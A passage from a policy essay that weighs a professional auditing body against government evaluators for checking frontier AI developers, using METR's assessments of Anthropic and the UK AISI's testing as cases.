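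The best argument for this is that experts already work outside government and can move quickly. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing its work there. An overseer could fix the weaknesses seen in the METR cases. Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from choosing whichever auditor accepts the most redactions, and waiting periods would limit moves between developers and auditors. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even when the public sees a shortened one.

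The objection is that the profession would be too close to the companies it audits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. SE Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR has also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. An overseer could ban some of these conflicts, but it would have to recruit its own experts from the same small community. The evidence on auditors whom their clients choose and pay is another reason for caution, and Brundage and colleagues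 call for other ways of paying auditors.

#### Government evaluators

Only a government can force a developer to open its records, and block a release if the developer refuses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison supports evaluation by public officials better than evaluation by METR, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors the way Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and foreign spies that they would not share with a private auditor, and they don't depend on the developer's fees. Several bills before Congress would move toward government assessment.

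Brundage and colleagues make the usual objection to relying entirely on governments, which is that they lack expertise, capacity and agility. They also want auditors to be free of political influence. A minister who has promised an AI boom, for example, may not welcome a bad report on the country's largest developer. AISI's tests suggest that a lack of skill is a smaller problem than critics assume, at least in Britain, since its staff found behaviour that mattered. But its decision to leave the internet connected shows that public evaluators also make mistakes, and a mistake by an institute with the most capable models and no safeguards could do great harm.

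These approaches can be used together, and the METR cases suggest where each is most needed. METR had the skill to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power, and Anthropic had the records. But METR had no authority to insist on the check, and neither accreditation nor a professional overseer would have given it that authority unless the law also obliged developers to submit to the audit. A regulator with that authority could have ordered the check and hired METR to do it.
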